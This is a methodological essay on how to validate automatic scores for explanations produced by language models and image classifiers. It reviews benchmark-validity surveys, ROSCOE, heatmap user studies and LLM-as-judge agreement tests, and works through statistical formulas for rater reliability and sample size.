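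Jacobs and Wallach describe a failure that resembles a shortcut. Software in the US healthcare system chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs, partly because their access to care differed. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

They also warn that comparing one unvalidated score with another can create a false sense of security, because both may have the same fault. If a tester compared the ICS with another contradiction detector, the two could agree because both respond to shared words.

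A larger test doesn't solve this problem. In the simplest model of measurement,

measured score = true value + error

Random errors cancel out when a tester averages over many explanations. But a score that penalises long explanations consistently underrates a model that writes at length, and averaging over more items makes the result more precise without correcting this bias.

A score also has to be reliable. It should give similar results when what it is meant to measure hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced teacher whose official effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year. Language models can give different explanations each time they answer, so a tester should run at least some items twice and check how much the scores change.

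### How often benchmarks provide evidence

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

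Even the 53.4% is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had an average agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers papers up to 2024 and mostly leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

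About 61% of the benchmarks measured something with several components. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component separately, but accept that combining them can be useful when no single measure is adequate. They also recommend checking whether a model's errors come from the quality being tested or from something else, such as trouble with the required answer format.

Other researchers have begun to test validity directly. Bell and colleagues tested the validity of shortcut benchmarks, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to examine 56 AI benchmarks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges.

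### What to compare each score with

The right comparison depends on what the score claims to measure.

| Score | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether the answers are right |
| Plausibility or coherence | Ratings by people who read the explanations |
| Faithfulness | Cues that the tester has shown to affect the answer |
| Usefulness | How well people do a task with and without the explanation |

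*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) used a planted cue to test attention weights. The researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Only these words could predict the label, and the model was over 97% accurate, so it must have used them. They received 8.6% of the model's attention weight, hardly more than their 7.9% share of all words, so the weights did not show that the model relied on them.

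Two other papers support Jacovi and Goldberg's argument for keeping human opinion out of faithfulness tests. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias. If a heatmap highlights the object in a picture, a viewer may conclude that the network used the object, even if it used something else. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists using human-annotated explanations as ground truth as one of its traps.

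People can test an explanation by using it, and *AttributionLab* accepts that human evaluation is still useful for debugging. If people who have seen a model's explanations can predict its answers to new questions better than people who haven't, the explanations must have helped them, whether or not anyone found them convincing. If the explanations don't help, the cause is less clear, since they could be unfaithful or just hard to understand.

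### Reasoning scores and expert ratings

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes the kind of comparison that Lituiev found missing from Shortcut Suite. Two of its 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning closely resemble Shortcut Suite's. One is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction between any two steps, much like the ICS without its cut-off. The other is a rescaled cosine similarity between the whole explanation and the input, much like the SFS.

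Five expert annotators looked for errors in model-written reasoning from five datasets, including arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and e-SNLI. Golovneva and colleagues then measured how well each score separated explanations with a given type of error from those without it. They report Somers' D, which for a yes-or-no label is 2 × AUROC − 1. The table converts their best results to AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The last column covers only the scores designed to detect contradictions between steps or with the input.

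| Dataset | Best ROSCOE score | Best contradiction score |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| e-SNLI | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| COSMOS-QA | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| SemEval | 0.77 | 0.69 |

These results are encouraging, but they overstate how well a score chosen in advance would do, because each figure is the highest over nine types of error. Eleven of the scores need no reference explanation, so there were 99 combinations of score and error for each dataset. About five of them would be statistically significant by chance even if the scores measured nothing. The highest figure for a contradiction score may also come from a type of error other than contradiction.

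Golovneva and colleagues also tested the scores on errors they had planted. The best score for each of those datasets had an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00, higher than on most of the human-rated sets. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but planted errors seem easier to detect than natural ones. A score that has passed only a test with planted errors still needs to be compared with human ratings.

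Cut-offs were another weakness. A threshold of about 0.95 on one score detected repeated steps in one dataset but would have flagged almost every explanation in another, including the unaltered ones. The ICS uses a cut-off of one third for all models and sets, and nobody has shown that it means the same thing for each.

### Heatmap scores and human accuracy

Studies of image classifiers have tested whether automatic explanation scores predict how much an explanation helps people. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 members of the public saw an image with a classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the classifier's label. Three automatic scores measured how well each heatmap matched a hand-drawn box around the object.

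For GradCAM heatmaps of everyday ImageNet images, scores for how closely the heatmap matched the object had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with the accuracy of people's decisions. For GradCAM on dog breeds, and for a second heatmap method on both sets of images, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Heatmaps that closely matched the object were therefore little or no more helpful than those that didn't.

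Noise may have hidden part of the relationship, since as few as two people saw some combinations of image and explanation. The analysis also used only images that the classifier labelled correctly, so it can't show whether the scores predict how well people detect mistakes.

As a control, the study showed some people a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object and does not use the classifier. Over all the ImageNet trials, people with this heatmap were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for GradCAM and 72.4% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. The real heatmaps apparently added almost nothing. Three similar training images of the predicted class worked better (76.1%), but on dog breeds people were less accurate with these images than with the confidence alone (57.2% against 61.7%).

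### Predicting the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured usefulness by how well people learned to predict a classifier. Their 1,150 participants first studied images along with the classifier's answers, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers to new images without any heatmaps. The main measure is

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

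The researchers averaged this over three sessions. One task used a classifier known to take a shortcut, telling huskies from wolves by the background. Another used leaves that non-experts find hard to classify, and a third used ImageNet pictures, half of which the classifier got wrong.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
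| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

GradCAM was clearly the most useful method for learning the shortcut. By the last session, people trained with it correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, against 62.9% for those trained without explanations. The control heatmap didn't help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier. But no method helped on ImageNet, where GradCAM did worst. The study is therefore good evidence that heatmaps can help people learn a classifier's simple background shortcut, but not that they help with errors in general.

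Colin and colleagues conclude that none of the faithfulness metrics they tested seemed to predict when an explanation would be useful. But with only six methods, a correlation within one task would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, a tester can't assume that a high faithfulness score means an explanation will help people.

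### What experts respond to

Experts' knowledge can mislead them when they judge explanations. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend a series of image classifiers. Each explanation highlighted a region that either agreed with expert knowledge or didn't, and came with a very high or very low faithfulness score. The researchers invented both the regions and the scores, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

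Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much each property raised the average answer for chest X-rays. The first figure in each pair is for cases where the other property was favourable, and the second is for cases where it was not.

| Group | Highlight agreed with medical knowledge | High faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |
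| Students | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.09 |

The doctors' trust depended mainly on whether the highlight agreed with what they knew. Participants the researchers had taught to identify butterflies responded the same way. Although the groups were small, these results strongly support the conclusion that experts judge explanations by their own knowledge.

The study's other conclusion, that laypeople rely on faithfulness, has much weaker support. Only one of four comparisons was statistically significant, and it came from a butterfly task. (The paper prints its significance threshold as 0.0001, but its results match 0.05/36, which is 0.0014.) For the X-rays, the faithfulness score influenced doctors at least as much as students.

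Participants in the study saw a faithfulness score printed beside each explanation, so they didn't have to judge faithfulness themselves. The doctors mostly gave the score less weight than their own knowledge. Experts' ratings of explanations will probably measure plausibility, however the tester words the question.

### A procedure for validating a score

A tester should first write down what the score is supposed to measure and what evidence would show that it doesn't. A score's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Subhash and colleagues found that different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. ROSCOE's "faithfulness" score measures how similar the reasoning steps are to the input.

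"Reasoning" needs a definition too. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on earlier results. They distinguish this from recalling a memorised answer and from picking the option most associated with the question. Under that definition, questions that a model could answer from memory can't be used to validate a reasoning score.

The sample of explanations should cover cue-aligned and cue-conflicting items, several models, and the full range of the score. A random sample may contain too few explanations at one end of that range. GPT-4's ICS was 11.3% on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap, so a random 40 of its explanations for those items would include only about four or five that passed. The tester can instead pick 20 passes and 20 failures, then reweight the results to estimate what a random sample would show.

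At least three people should rate each explanation without seeing its score, the name of the model or whether the answer was right. Raters who know an answer is wrong may give its explanation a lower rating, which would make scores that merely track accuracy seem to agree better with human judgement. On easy items such as those in HANS, raters can work out the right answer, so the tester should also analyse right and wrong answers separately.

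**Report how well the raters agree.** Disagreement between raters limits the correlation that any score can reach. If the reliability of the ratings is R, where 1 means no random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R

If the true correlation between a score and human judgement is 0.60 and a single rater's reliability is 0.40, the observed correlation will be about 0.38. Averaging three such raters increases the reliability to 0.67 and the observed correlation to 0.49. Without figures for rater agreement, a reader can't tell whether a low correlation is due to a poor score or unreliable ratings.

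It helps to compute the correlation between score and human rating within each model, because a correlation over all models can be misleading. Suppose two models differ by two within-model standard deviations in both average score and average human rating, but the score and the rating are unrelated within each model. The correlation over all the explanations is then 0.5. The score separates the two models, perhaps only because one writes better English, but it doesn't help find either model's bad explanations.

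**Control for length and accuracy.** If z is the length of an explanation, the correlation between score x and rating y after allowing for length is

r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings, but longer explanations tend to get lower scores (a correlation of −0.60) and lower ratings (−0.50). After allowing for length, the correlation between score and ratings is only 0.14, so length accounts for most of their agreement. The tester can allow for accuracy in the same way, coding right answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0.

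A tester who uses human ratings to choose the weights of a composite has to test it on other items, because the weights will partly fit noise in those ratings. Even five measures unrelated to the ratings would account for about 10% of the variation in 50 ratings, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.3. All explanations of the same item should go into the same half of the data, so that the test items are new.

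### How many explanations to rate

A correlation from a small sample is very uncertain. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r with sample size n, the tester converts r with Fisher's formula, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both results back to correlations. The table gives the intervals for a correlation of 0.30.

| Explanations rated | 95% interval |
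|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| 400 | 0.21 to 0.39 |

With 50 explanations, the tester can't tell whether the score is almost worthless or quite good. With 400, the tester can be fairly sure that the score has a real but modest relationship with human judgement. At the rate Lee and colleagues estimated, three ratings for each of 400 explanations would cost $240. A tester who wants the same precision for cue-aligned and cue-conflicting items separately needs 400 explanations for each type. The intervals assume that the explanations are independent, so ten explanations of the same item give less information than ten explanations of different items.

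A correlation of 0.30 means the score accounts for 9% of the variation in the ratings. That is too little to decide whether a particular explanation is good. It may be enough to compare two models' average scores over many items, provided the score's errors are random and don't favour either model.

### Replacing the raters with a model

Human ratings are slow to collect, so many testers would rather use a language model as the judge. Researchers usually report how often the model agrees with the majority of the raters, but there is no accepted threshold for good enough agreement. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon, Reichart and Dror propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

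The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares that person with the model. On each item, the one whose label is closer to the labels of the remaining raters wins, and ties count for both. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model wins or ties, and ρ_h the share on which the person does. The model beats that rater if ρ_f is significantly higher than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. If d is the difference ρ_h − ρ_f and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, the test statistic for n items is

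t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for testing several raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement where mistakes have serious consequences.

Suppose the model wins on 15 of 100 explanations, the omitted rater wins on 13, and they tie on 72. Then ρ_f is 0.87 and ρ_h is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.10, t is −2.26 and the p-value is about 0.01. If the results are the same for all three raters, the model passes. With no allowance, t is −0.38 and the p-value is about 0.35, so it fails. The outcome depends on the allowance, so a tester should set it before seeing the data.

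Passing therefore means only that the model is not much worse than a typical rater at matching the others, so a model that passes can still be wrong. Even a judge that approves every explanation could pass if people approve most of them and seldom reject the same ones. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for such unbalanced labels. Both versions need each rater's own labels, so the 86% agreement that Lee and colleagues report for their judge isn't enough to run either.

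Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. This is a lenient summary, because they tried up to 24 combinations on each dataset, while a tester normally has to choose one model and prompt. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also old by now.

According to *AltRA-Test* (2026), the original test was designed for data in which the same people rate every item. The paper's version drops that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a few human labels for each and replaces one of them with the model's label. The model passes if the mixed panel agrees nearly as well as the all-human one. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task, so a model's pass on one kind of explanation is weak evidence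 that it would pass on another.

Neither test can validate a judge of faithfulness if people assigned the labels by reading the explanations. The tester should instead give the judge explanations of answers that a planted cue is known to have changed, and count how often it correctly identifies whether the explanation mentions that the cue was used.
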